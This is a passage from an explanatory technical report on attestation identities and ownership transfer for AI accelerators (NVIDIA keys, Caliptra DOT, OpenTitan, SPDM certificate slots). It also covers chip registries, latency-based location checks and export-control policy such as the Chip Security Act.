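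The network card may have an identity too. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, uses DICE. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, its certificate chain has six levels. NVIDIA installs the fourth certificate in write-protected memory during production, and the card creates the fifth and sixth each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and first replaceable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the main firmware.

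An SPDM device stores certificate chains in numbered slots. BlueField-3 keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0, and customers can put their own in additional slots. The external roots of trust don't support attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

| Component | What its key does | Who certifies the key |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or Blackwell GPU | The fused key certifies the AK, which signs reports | NVIDIA |
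| BlueField-3 network card | The last key in the chain signs firmware measurements | NVIDIA in slot 0; customers can add other chains |
| External root of trust in a switch tray | Signs firmware measurements | NVIDIA only |
| Initial attestation key (IAK) in the switch tray's TPM | Signs the tray's boot record | NVIDIA |
| Endorsement key (EK) in the switch tray's TPM | Decrypts, to prove which TPM it is | The TPM's manufacturer |
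| AK in the server's own TPM | Signs the server's boot record | A privacy CA that the owner chooses |

NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) says the switch tray's IAK and EK both come from the endorsement hierarchy. If the IAK is a primary key there, the bank should be able to re-create it after clearing the tray's TPM.

Giving each part its own identity doesn't show that the parts belong together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. Intel's attestation service can check the processor's report, send the GPU's report to NVIDIA and put both results in one signed token, but the two reports are still independent pieces of evidence.

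An attacker could exploit this with a relay. Suppose a verifier challenges the network card in one server, and malware there forwards the challenge to a genuine card elsewhere. The reply has a valid signature, but it describes the wrong card. Confidential computing makes this harder for GPUs, because the virtual machine and the GPU also agree on secret keys for their traffic.

The problem grows with the number of parts. Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack-scale system that follows Blackwell, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. In a conference talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026) say that one challenge NVIDIA has met is binding separate components together so that an attacker can't relay messages or substitute parts. For a used rack, the bank would need a list of the parts that should be there and would have to update it after every repair.

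### The fused key and the endorsement key compared

The permanent keys in an accelerator and a TPM both lead back to a manufacturer, but they work differently:

| | NVIDIA's fused key | Caliptra's IDevID key | Usual EK in a TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | The fuses contain the key | The chip derives it from a secret in the fuses | The TPM derives it from the endorsement seed |
| What it does | Signs the AK's certificate | Signs the LDevID's certificate | Decrypts a privacy CA's challenge |
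| Who sees it during attestation | Every verifier | Any verifier that checks the full chain | Only the privacy CA |
| After a firmware update | Stays the same | Stays the same | Normally stays the same |
| Can it change? | No | No | Only if the TPM can replace its seed |

Because the fused key can sign, the GPU can certify a new attestation key (AK) itself in the time it takes to restart. This is simpler to run across thousands of machines than certification through a privacy certificate authority (CA).

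A permanent identity reduces privacy because every verifier receives the same device identity certificate. The hosting company's former customers could recognise a GPU when the bank offers it for rent, and two customers could compare records and learn that they had rented the same GPU. Most data-centre owners would probably accept this. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar judgement when it allows EKs in servers to sign. It would matter more to an owner who didn't want others to know where its hardware came from or how often it moved.

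It is also hard to recover from the leak of a permanent key. If an attacker extracted the fused key from one of the bank's GPUs, NVIDIA could revoke the certificate, but the GPU could then no longer prove that it was genuine. It could presumably still run ordinary jobs, but customers who require attestation would refuse it, and its resale value would fall. If the owner of a Caliptra chip had recorded its LDevID before the IDevID key leaked, the owner could still use that record to recognise the chip. A later buyer could do so only if the owner passed on the record.

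## How do owners take over and give up an accelerator?

The bank can't change the identity that a manufacturer gave an accelerator, but some designs let an owner add a firmware-signing key and issue its own certificate for that identity. The key determines what firmware the device will run. The certificate lets the owner's verifiers check the device's identity without relying on the manufacturer's certificates. An owner can install either one alone, and a seller has to remove them separately.

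The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, has specifications for both certificates and firmware keys. The certificate specification is an unfinished draft, while the one for firmware keys, Device Ownership Transfer (DOT), has reached version 1.0.

### Why an owner issues its own certificates

The Open Compute Project's draft on certificates gives several reasons for an owner to certify a device again after delivery. For example, if the hosting company buys from six manufacturers, its verifiers would normally need six root keys, but they need only the company's own if it certifies every device itself.

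The hosting company also becomes less dependent on each manufacturer's security. An attacker who steals a manufacturer's signing key can certify fake accelerators, but verifiers that accept only the hosting company's root will reject them. The company has to trust the manufacturer's certificate only once, when it issues its own certificate for the accelerator.

The owner can choose which of the device's keys to certify. Certifying the LDevID key after setting field entropy protects against someone who copied the device secret before delivery. If the owner certifies a key that depends on firmware, a verifier can tell from a valid signature by that key that the firmware is the same as when the owner issued the certificate.

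### How the device proves that it holds the key

To get a certificate, a device sends a certificate signing request containing the public key to be certified. SPDM 1.3 has a command for this, but the device signs the request only with the matching private key. The signature proves that someone has the private key, but not that an accelerator does. Malware on the server could generate a key pair and send an equally valid request.

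The Open Compute Project's solution is to put the request inside a second signed message:

1. The owner checks the device using the manufacturer's certificate chain.
2. The owner sends a 32-byte nonce and the number of the key it wants to certify.
3. The device returns the request, the nonce and a list of what the key depends on, such as the first replaceable firmware or a key that the owner installed. It signs all of this with an attestation key (AK) that leads back to a chain the owner trusts.
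4. The owner checks the signature and the nonce, then issues the certificate and stores it in the device.

A device that can't sign a request with its LDevID key can fill the request's own signature field with zeros, because the AK's signature on the outer message still attests to the LDevID key. IETF's *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2024), an internet standards draft, takes a similar approach for hardware in general by letting a device send evidence about itself with a request.

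### How several certificate chains share one device

SPDM has eight slots for certificate chains, numbered 0 to 7, and a verifier chooses a slot when it asks for an attestation. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* assigns Caliptra's slots by default as follows:

| Slot | Whose chain it holds | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manufacturer | No |
| 1 | Nobody; reserved for future use | Not in use |
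| 2 | Owner | Yes, with the owner's authorization |
| 3 | Tenant, such as a customer leasing the device | Yes, with the tenant's authorization |

The hosting company and its tenant can therefore check the same accelerator, each against its own root key.

Without access control, an attacker could install a false certificate, block the rightful owner's slot or wear out the flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra therefore uses SPDM Authorization, a companion standard under which the owner and the tenant each have a credential for approving changes to their slot. CHIPS Alliance considered installing certificates in a secure room and then locking the device permanently. It rejected this because resale would need a special way to unlock the device, and because tenants usually install their certificates while the device is in a working data centre.

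If the hosting company sells an accelerator without handing over or replacing the owner's credential, the bank may be unable to put its own chain in slot 2.

### Why a deactivated certificate still needs revoking

When a key changes because one of its inputs changed, the Open Compute Project calls the old certificate "deactivated". The device no longer has the matching key, although the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked. If the input returns to its earlier value, as when an owner reverses a faulty firmware update, the device derives the old key again and the certificate works as before.

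When a device changes hands, the new owner may be able to pass it off as the previous owner's. Suppose the hosting company certified Caliptra's first firmware key, which depends on the first replaceable firmware and the owner's firmware-signing key. When the bank installs its own signing key, the firmware key changes and no longer matches the hosting company's certificate. But the bank could later reinstall the hosting company's public key, since DOT requires no signature for this, and load an old copy of the company's signed firmware. The accelerator should then derive the old firmware key, and verifiers that still trusted the certificate would mistake the accelerator for the hosting company's.

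The LDevID certificate that the hosting company issued still matches after the sale, whatever firmware the bank runs. It permanently stops matching only if the bank burns field entropy into a free slot.

The hosting company should therefore revoke its certificates when it sells the accelerator, for instance by adding them to a certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers must reject. The draft leaves revocation out of scope, so each owner has to arrange it.

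Other parts of the draft are unfinished. The sections on discovering a device's keys and on confidential computing are blank, and those on installing a certificate and selecting one during attestation contain little more than the name of a command or field. Fabrizio Damato of AMD proposed text for the installation section in *Device Identity Provisioning* (2025) and for the key-discovery section in *device-identity-provisioning* (2026). The second proposal was still open in June 2026. Caliptra's guide already uses a command that reports who owns each slot, but that command appears in the 2025 proposal and not in the draft. Until the Open Compute Project settles these details, devices from different manufacturers may not work with the same provisioning software.

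### The two keys and four states of DOT

DOT gives an owner "strong assurance" that a device runs only firmware the owner has approved. Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, who wrote the specification, designed the owner's signature as an extra layer. If the manufacturer also signs the firmware, the device checks both signatures.

An owner could get the same control by burning a public key into the chip's fuses, but the chip would then be tied to that owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an article that makes the case for DOT, argues that permanent keys lead companies to scrap hardware that others could use. DOT avoids this by making the owner's keys removable. It uses two key pairs, and the device stores only their public halves:

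- The code authentication key (CAK) checks the owner's signature on firmware.
- The locking authorization key (LAK) checks commands that replace the CAK or give up ownership.

The owner needs the CAK's private half for every firmware release but can keep the LAK's private half offline most of the time. A device is in one of four states:

| State | Keys in the device | Firmware it accepts | After a power cycle |
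|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | Neither | The manufacturer's | No change |
| Volatile | CAK, in temporary memory | Firmware the owner has signed | Uninitialized |
| Locked | CAK and LAK | Firmware the owner has signed | No change |
| Disabled | LAK only | The manufacturer's | No change |

The volatile state suits an owner whose servers have a separate security chip that can supply the CAK at every start. The locked state suits an owner who wants the CAK to stay in place when the power fails. An owner who is content with the manufacturer's firmware can choose the disabled state, which stops anyone else from installing a CAK. Hillier and Zhang advise against this state unless the manufacturer signs all the firmware and settings.

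### Installing, locking, rotating and unlocking

An owner takes over an uninitialized device by sending it a CAK with the install command. The command needs no signature, and the device then refuses any other CAK until it returns to the uninitialized state.

To lock the device, the owner sends the public half of the LAK and signs the command with the private half. The signature shows that the owner has the private key before the device starts to depend on it. Without this check, a mistake in copying the public key could lock the owner out.

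The rotate command replaces the CAK while the device stays locked, and it also needs a signature from the LAK. In Hillier and Zhang's specification, this signature covers only the new CAK, so someone who recorded an old command might be able to resend it and restore a retired key. Caliptra's version probably prevents this. According to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*, each rotation burns two fuses, and the command works only while the number of burned fuses is below a stated limit.

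To unlock the device, the owner asks it for a challenge, signs the challenge with the LAK's private half and sends the result back. The device then erases the LAK and moves the CAK to temporary memory. The next power cycle removes the CAK too.

When locking the device, the owner chooses the challenge. It can be a new random number each time, an identifier unique to the device, or a fixed value. A fixed value is the easiest to manage, but an attacker who saw one signed reply could use it to unlock every device with the same LAK and value. With a device identifier, the reply would work only on that device, but it would work again if the owner relocked the device with the same LAK.

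### How Caliptra remembers its owner

Caliptra stores the CAK and LAK in ordinary flash memory, which an attacker may be able to rewrite. CHIPS Alliance's design document for this feature, *Device Ownership Transfer*, protects them with a row of fuses that works as a counter. Each lock or unlock burns one more fuse. An even count means that no owner is locked in, and an odd count means that the device is locked or disabled. The chip calculates:

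sealing key = KDF(root key, count)

tag = HMAC(sealing key, CAK ‖ LAK ‖ other data)

KDF is a function that derives one key from another, and the root key is unique to the chip. When a locked chip starts, it recalculates the tag and compares it with the one in flash.

Suppose the hosting company locks a new accelerator, which raises the count from 0 to 1. If the company then unlocks the accelerator and the bank locks it, the count rises to 3. A saved copy of the hosting company's record has a tag made with count 1, so the chip rejects it. The chip also rejects a record from another chip, because that chip has a different root key.

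The chip writes the new record and checks it before burning the fuse. If it burned the fuse first and then lost power, it would start up locked without a valid record and need recovery. An owner can keep a backup of the record for recovery, but the backup restores the same owner and keys, so it doesn't help someone who has lost the LAK's private half.

CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives 256 fuses as the default, enough for 128 cycles of locking and unlocking, and recommends at least 64. Once they run out, the chip can no longer change its locked owner and supports only volatile ownership. Resale alone is unlikely to use up 256 fuses, but leasing might. If the hosting company rotated the CAK to each tenant's key and back, each lease would burn four fuses, and daily leases would use up all 256 in about two months.

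A chip maker can also burn a hash of an owner's key into separate fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the chip uses that key whenever DOT doesn't supply a CAK. Unlocking an accelerator that has such a hash returns control to whoever holds that key. DOT can't remove the hash, so the bank should ask whether anyone has burned one.

### What decommissioning erases

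When an owner retires a device, DOT removes the CAK and the LAK. It also resets the minimum firmware version to the manufacturer's, discarding any stricter limit the owner had set. If the hosting company had blocked an old version with a known flaw, that version might run again after the sale. The bank can set its own minimum when it installs its CAK.

DOT doesn't cover the owner's certificates, the credential that controls slot 2, or any field entropy. The seller has to deal with the certificates and the credential separately.

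### Repairs and the manufacturer's override

Customers often return faulty devices without unlocking them, sometimes because they have lost the key. DOT therefore has an override command that returns a locked or disabled device to the uninitialized state. The manufacturer doesn't need the owner's consent to use it, but must sign a random challenge with a recovery key, and the device checks the signature.

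Whoever controls the recovery key can therefore end anyone's ownership of a device they can reach. They don't learn the owner's private keys, but they can then install their own CAK. Manufacturers can let owners switch off the override when installing the LAK. An owner who does so and then loses the LAK's private key can never unlock the device, so Hillier and Zhang let manufacturers decide whether to offer this option.

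In Caliptra, the override works only if the chip maker has burned a hash of the recovery key into the fuses. Under CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, the chip's startup code enters recovery only when the ownership record is missing or damaged. If the owner has lost the LAK but the record is intact, the repair technician would probably have to erase the record first.

### Should the previous owner approve the next one?

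DOT relies on trust on first use, meaning an uninitialized device accepts the first owner to install a key. Earlier proposals required the manufacturer to authorize the first owner, and each owner to authorize the next. Hillier and Zhang argue that these approvals are too much work for companies with very large numbers of devices, especially when they deploy or retire them. DOT requires an owner's approval only to give up a device, so a seller doesn't need to know who will buy it.

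An attacker could take ownership of the accelerator before the bank does. Someone who intercepts it during delivery could install and lock their own keys. If the device checks only the owner's signature, the attacker could then install malicious firmware. If it also checks the manufacturer's signature, the attacker can't run arbitrary firmware but can still make the device useless to the bank. In the volatile state, malware on the server could send its own CAK after each restart, before the owner's security chip sends the correct one.

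Hillier and Zhang accept this risk and rely on attestation to detect a takeover and on the override to reverse it. They recommend that devices report their DOT state and both keys. This should work well for a company that checks every device before using it. It gives less protection to a small buyer without a verifier, and even a buyer who detects the problem may have to return the device to the manufacturer.

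The hosting company could reduce the risk by shipping the accelerator locked, so that an attacker could not take it over in transit. When it arrived, the bank would request the challenge and send it to the hosting company, which would sign it and return the reply. But the two companies would have to cooperate, which DOT was meant to make unnecessary.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, builds that cooperation into the transfer. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the specification for this process, a sale works as follows:

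1. The seller erases its secrets and unlocks the chip with a signed command.
2. The buyer creates its keys and sends the public halves to the seller.
3. The seller signs the buyer's public keys. The chip's maker can do this instead.
4. The chip checks the signature, erases the seller's data and generates a new random secret for the buyer.
5. The chip starts the buyer's firmware. If this succeeds, it disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

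A thief who intercepts the unlocked chip can't become its owner without a signature from the seller or the chip's maker. The new secret also gives each owner a new attestation identity, whereas Caliptra's LDevID can change only twice. The main drawback is that if an owner loses its keys while the chip is locked, the chip's maker can't unlock it. The maker can approve a new owner only for an unlocked chip, so there is no equivalent of DOT's override.

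OpenTitan also has a draft description of the chip's boot software, in which approval is optional. The seller can unlock the chip for one named buyer or for anyone. Unlocking it for anyone is close to DOT's approach and carries the same risk during delivery. An owner can also prevent the unlock key from being used to transfer the chip, which limits the damage if someone steals that key.

### One accelerator from delivery to repair

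Suppose the hosting company buys an accelerator whose Caliptra chip supports both DOT and owner certificates. It leases the accelerator to a laboratory and later sells it to the bank, which returns it to the manufacturer for repair. The manufacturer's chain stays in slot 0 throughout. The number after each state shows how many fuses have been burned.

| Step | State | CAK | LAK | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
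|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Uninitialized, 0 | None | None | Empty | Empty |
| Hosting company takes over | Locked, 1 | Hosting company's | Hosting company's | Hosting company's certificate | Empty |
| Lease begins | Locked, 3 | Laboratory's | Hosting company's | Hosting company's certificate | Laboratory's certificate |
| Lease ends | Locked, 5 | Hosting company's | Hosting company's | Hosting company's certificate | Laboratory's certificate, deactivated |
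| Ready for sale | Uninitialized, 6 | None | None | Empty | Empty |
| Bank takes over | Locked, 7 | Bank's | Bank's | Bank's certificate | Empty |
| Manufacturer repairs it | Uninitialized, 8 | None | None | Bank's certificate | Empty |
| Bank takes over again | Locked, 9 | Bank's | Bank's | Bank's certificate | Empty |

To take over an accelerator, the hosting company checks it through slot 0 and burns entropy into one of the two field entropy slots. It then installs its CAK, locks the device with its LAK, and certifies the new LDevID key.

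To lease out the accelerator, the hosting company rotates the CAK to the laboratory's key but keeps its own LAK, so it can take the accelerator back when the lease ends. Hillier and Zhang suggest this arrangement for tenants and one other, in which the tenant's CAK is volatile and the owner controls the security chip that supplies it. Either way, the two companies have to agree on which firmware to sign with the tenant's key. If the owner needed to keep some firmware under its sole control, the device would have to check a separate tenant signature, which DOT doesn't yet support.

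The laboratory certifies the first firmware key. If the hosting company replaces the CAK or that firmware during the lease, the certificate stops matching and the laboratory's verifier can raise an alarm.

When the lease ends, the hosting company rotates the CAK back to its own key, which deactivates the laboratory's certificate. The laboratory should still revoke the certificate, because the hosting company has the LAK and could make the certificate work again by restoring the laboratory's CAK and firmware.

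To sell the accelerator to the bank, the hosting company revokes its certificate, clears slots 2 and 3, and gives up the credential for slot 2. It then unlocks the accelerator and switches it off. The bank checks that the state is uninitialized, burns field entropy into the remaining slot, and installs its own keys and certificate. The hosting company's old certificate can never match this accelerator again.

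The bank could unlock the accelerator before sending it back for repair. If the fault prevents this, the manufacturer uses the override. The bank's certificate probably stays in slot 2, since CHIPS Alliance describes the override as changing only the fuse count and the ownership record. If the bank gets the same chip back, it can check the chip against that certificate before locking it again. If the bank gets a replacement, it has to revoke the certificate and enrol the new chip from the beginning. The old chip might be repaired and sold to someone else with the bank's certificate still in it.

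If the hosting company loses the LAK's private half before the sale, it can't unlock the accelerator or rotate the CAK to the bank's key. The accelerator stays locked at count 5, with the hosting company's CAK, LAK and slot 2 certificate in place. If the company still has the CAK's private half, it could sign firmware for the bank, but the bank would need the company's help with every update.

A better solution is to send the accelerator to the manufacturer before the sale. The override would remove the CAK and LAK and raise the count to 6, and the bank could then take over as usual. The hosting company would still have to revoke its certificate. If the override is unavailable, the bank should not buy the accelerator unless it is willing to depend on the hosting company for firmware.

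### Which products support this?

These designs are further along in documents than in hardware that a buyer can identify. CHIPS Alliance's article describes the Caliptra project as "implementing" DOT but names no product that has it. According to the design document, the reference code doesn't yet compute the hash of the manufacturer's recovery key in the documented format. A chip with Caliptra may still lack DOT, because DOT also needs a companion microcontroller that not every design includes.

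NVIDIA employees wrote the DOT specification, but that doesn't show that NVIDIA's GPUs support it. Owners of NVIDIA's secured BlueField network cards can choose the operating system but can't replace the firmware beneath it. NVIDIA ships these cards with its own signed firmware and a hash of its key in the fuses, but owners can enrol their own key for the program that loads the operating system.

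Owner certificates are also at an early stage. Caliptra's guide requires SPDM 1.3 or later, while NVIDIA lists version 1.1 for a root of trust in its network switches. The manual for its NVLink switches shows a device certificate chain in slot 0. BlueField-3 has additional slots for customers' certificate chains, which is part of what the Open Compute Project proposes.

OpenTitan's specification allows manufacturers to make chips with a fixed owner, so an OpenTitan chip may not support ownership transfers. For any of these designs, the buyer has to ask about the exact model. If a seller claims that an accelerator supports DOT, the buyer can ask to see its reply to the DOT_GET_INFO command, which gives the specification version, the current state and digests of the CAK and LAK.

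## Which parts of the TPM design carry over to accelerators?

Like TPMs, accelerators can have a permanent identity that the manufacturer certifies. Unlike TPMs, they have no single command that removes an owner, and their designs do less to hide the identity from verifiers.

| TPM element | In accelerators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, factory-certified identity | Present | NVIDIA's fused key and Caliptra's IDevID key both provide one |
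| Owner secret that one command replaces | Partial | OpenTitan makes a new secret for each owner, but Caliptra's field entropy can change only twice |
| Certification of an owner's keys against the permanent key | Partial | The method exists, but the standard is unfinished and some NVIDIA parts accept only NVIDIA's certificates |
| Encrypted challenge to certify an attestation key (AK) | Unnecessary | The permanent key can sign the AK's certificate itself |
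| Anonymous attestation | Absent | Verifiers see the device's permanent identity |
| Recovery when an owner loses a password or key | Partial | DOT has an override, but it needs the manufacturer's signature |
| Protected storage for the owner's key files | Mostly unnecessary | The server's own TPM can do this |

### A new secret for each owner

Clearing a TPM replaces its storage seed, which makes the old owner's key files unusable and gives the next owner keys that no earlier certificate matches. Disabling old key files matters less on an accelerator, because owners can keep their long-term keys elsewhere in the server. Each new owner still needs fresh keys, though, and a used Caliptra chip may have no free slot for the new field entropy used to derive them.

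Caliptra's fuse counter, which goes up with each lock or unlock, could help. Designers could derive an identity key from it:

owner identity key = KeyGen(KDF(device secret, count))

Each new owner would get a new key until the fuses ran out, and the chip could never go back to an earlier key. But the key would change whenever an owner rotated the firmware-signing key, so the owner would have to issue a new certificate. The method would also be weaker than giving a TPM a new random seed, because someone who had copied the device secret could calculate the key for every fuse count.

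Even with this change, a seller would have to unlock the accelerator, empty the certificate slots and give up the credential that controls them. One command could do all three, but it would need the owner's authorization, since otherwise malware could use it to take the accelerator out of service.

### Who should be able to reset a locked accelerator?

A thief can usually clear a stolen PC's TPM, but doing so doesn't give them the data it protects. An accelerator is worth stealing for the hardware itself, and a reset that anyone could run would let a thief unlock it and then use or sell it.

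DOT's requirement for a manufacturer's signature is therefore reasonable. The manufacturer can ask for proof of purchase before it resets the device. But it can also refuse, charge a high price or go out of business. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping a backup of the unlocking key elsewhere.

### Do accelerators need privacy?

The Trusted Computing Group's EK profile divides TPMs into two classes. User device TPMs are associated with a particular person and are typically found in a PC or phone. Non-user device TPMs are associated with an enterprise and are found in equipment such as routers, servers and printers. For enterprise equipment, the group considers unique identification critical and privacy less important.

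A data-centre accelerator seems to fit the enterprise class, since its identity doesn't point to one person. But that class also includes virtual servers in a cloud, where the owner and the user may be different companies. The owner of rented accelerators may want to hide the size of its fleet, and a tenant may want to hide how much computing power it uses.

Permanent identities can reveal both. Suppose a tenant rents 200 GPUs from the hosting company in March and 200 in April, and finds that 10 of them are the same. If the company assigns GPUs at random, the tenant can estimate the size of the fleet:

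fleet ≈ (200 × 200) / 10 = 4,000

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Two tenants could also do this by comparing their records. A tenant that later saw the same GPUs at a provider in another country would learn that the hosting company had moved or sold them. An attestation service that checks every GPU at the start of a job could estimate the job's size.

Accelerators belong only partly to the enterprise class. The owner, the manufacturer and perhaps a regulator have good reasons to recognise a particular chip, but a tenant usually needs to know only that the chip is genuine and runs acceptable firmware. A privacy CA could check the permanent identity and certify a new AK for each lease. The CA should be independent of the hosting company, because tenants use confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust that company. A graphics card in a home computer belongs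 in the user class.

### What a chip registry would need

A chip registry is a database of AI chips and their owners. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining a central registry with location checks so that regulators can verify that chips are not in restricted places.

The registry needs a device identity that survives resale. A fused key or an IDevID key provides one, but an LDevID key doesn't, because an owner can change it. The registry also has to keep its own record of the current owner, because the permanent identity identifies only the device. Finally, it needs proof that the seller has given up control.

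A TPM offers only indirect evidence of this, such as a clock that has recently gone back to zero. DOT could do better, because Hillier and Zhang recommend that devices include their ownership state and keys in their attestations. A registry could use this when the hosting company sells an accelerator to the bank:

1. The hosting company signs a notice that names the accelerator and the bank.
2. The registry sends a nonce, and the accelerator returns a signed report that it has no owner keys.
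3. The bank installs its own keys, and the accelerator returns a second report with digests of them.
4. The bank confirms that it has the accelerator, and the registry changes the owner.

The notice is needed because the accelerator's report doesn't show that a sale took place. An accelerator whose owner never used DOT gives the same report, and so does a stolen one after a manufacturer's reset. The report is needed because the hosting company could sign the notice but leave its keys in the device.

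The registry must also be able to trust the firmware that produces the report. If the hosting company alone signs that firmware, it could write a version that always reports "no owner". Hillier and Zhang see a similar risk in leasing, so when a tenant holds the firmware-signing key, they require the manufacturer to also sign the part that handles ownership commands. A registry should require the manufacturer's signature on that part for every chip.

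The registry also has to record leases, repairs and scrapping. If the manufacturer replaces a faulty chip, it has to add the new chip and mark the old one as returned. Otherwise an honest owner would seem to have lost a chip, and a smuggler could claim that a missing chip had gone for repair.

### How a location check works

The most promising method, according to IAPS, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a trusted server can calculate the greatest possible distance:

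distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a nonce to one of the hosting company's accelerators and gets a signed answer in 3 milliseconds. The accelerator is then within 300 kilometres, a range that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but not China. An accelerator in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

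A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer, because they can't make the signal travel faster. IAPS therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. Indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

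The accelerator must sign its answers with a key that can't leave the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign answers for an accelerator in Shenzhen.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared this method with inspections in person, by mail and by video, with inventory software, and with other kinds of geolocation. The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

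A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, but it concerns remote use rather than smuggling, and regulators can address remote use separately. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Officials need customer records as well as chip locations to enforce that rule.

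### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for checking where exported chips end up is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

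The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and would have to use techniques already feasible when the act became law.

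The requirement covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it could apply when a hosting company in Malaysia sells used accelerators to a bank there. But the department could meet the requirement without using the chips' identity keys, because periodic audits at the owner's site would count as a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be random. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

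The act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Senator Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no other lawmaker's approval was needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. The final wording could differ from the committee's version.

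In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had agreed in private, though never in writing, that the company could do it. Foster has an interest in the bill, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment, but the company's software supports the view that at least a rough check is possible.

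### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software

NVIDIA announced this software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for monitoring GPUs across data centres. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power) outside the United States to use the tool, which is free. NVIDIA's stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

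EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the GPUs are where they should be. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

The requirement applies to a group of NVIDIA's customers, so it may not apply to a GPU's next owner. If a neocloud sold its GPUs to a bank that wasn't a cloud provider, the bank might have no duty to run the software. NVIDIA would then see the GPUs disappear from the neocloud's fleet but couldn't tell from that alone whether the neocloud had sold, scrapped or smuggled them. A registry with a transfer procedure would help close this gap.

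### The case for a persistent identity

The main argument for a persistent identity is that regulators lose track of chips after export. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the US export-control agency has no reliable way to know where the chips end up. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

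With a registry, an agency could ask the last recorded owner about a missing chip. The record would also help honest buyers avoid stolen hardware. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, says that location checks could let the United States approve more exports, because officials would need fewer broad restrictions. This depends on whether officials trust the checks enough to relax the rules.

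### Surveillance

The operator of a registry that checks every chip would learn how large each company's fleet is, how fast it is growing and when it moves. A foreign government might not want US officials to have such a record of its data centres, and CSIS asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in US technology.

CAIS Action Fund replies that timed messages protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is fair for a single check, which gives a rough distance and does not reveal what the chip is doing. It is less convincing for a long series of checks on a whole fleet. Fleet Intelligence also collects more than timing data, since its original purpose was to monitor GPU performance.

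Limiting the data would address part of the objection. An independent operator could run the trusted servers and report only whether each chip was in an approved country. It could check once a month and delete the timings afterwards. But owners would have to trust the operator to keep to these limits.

### Vendor power

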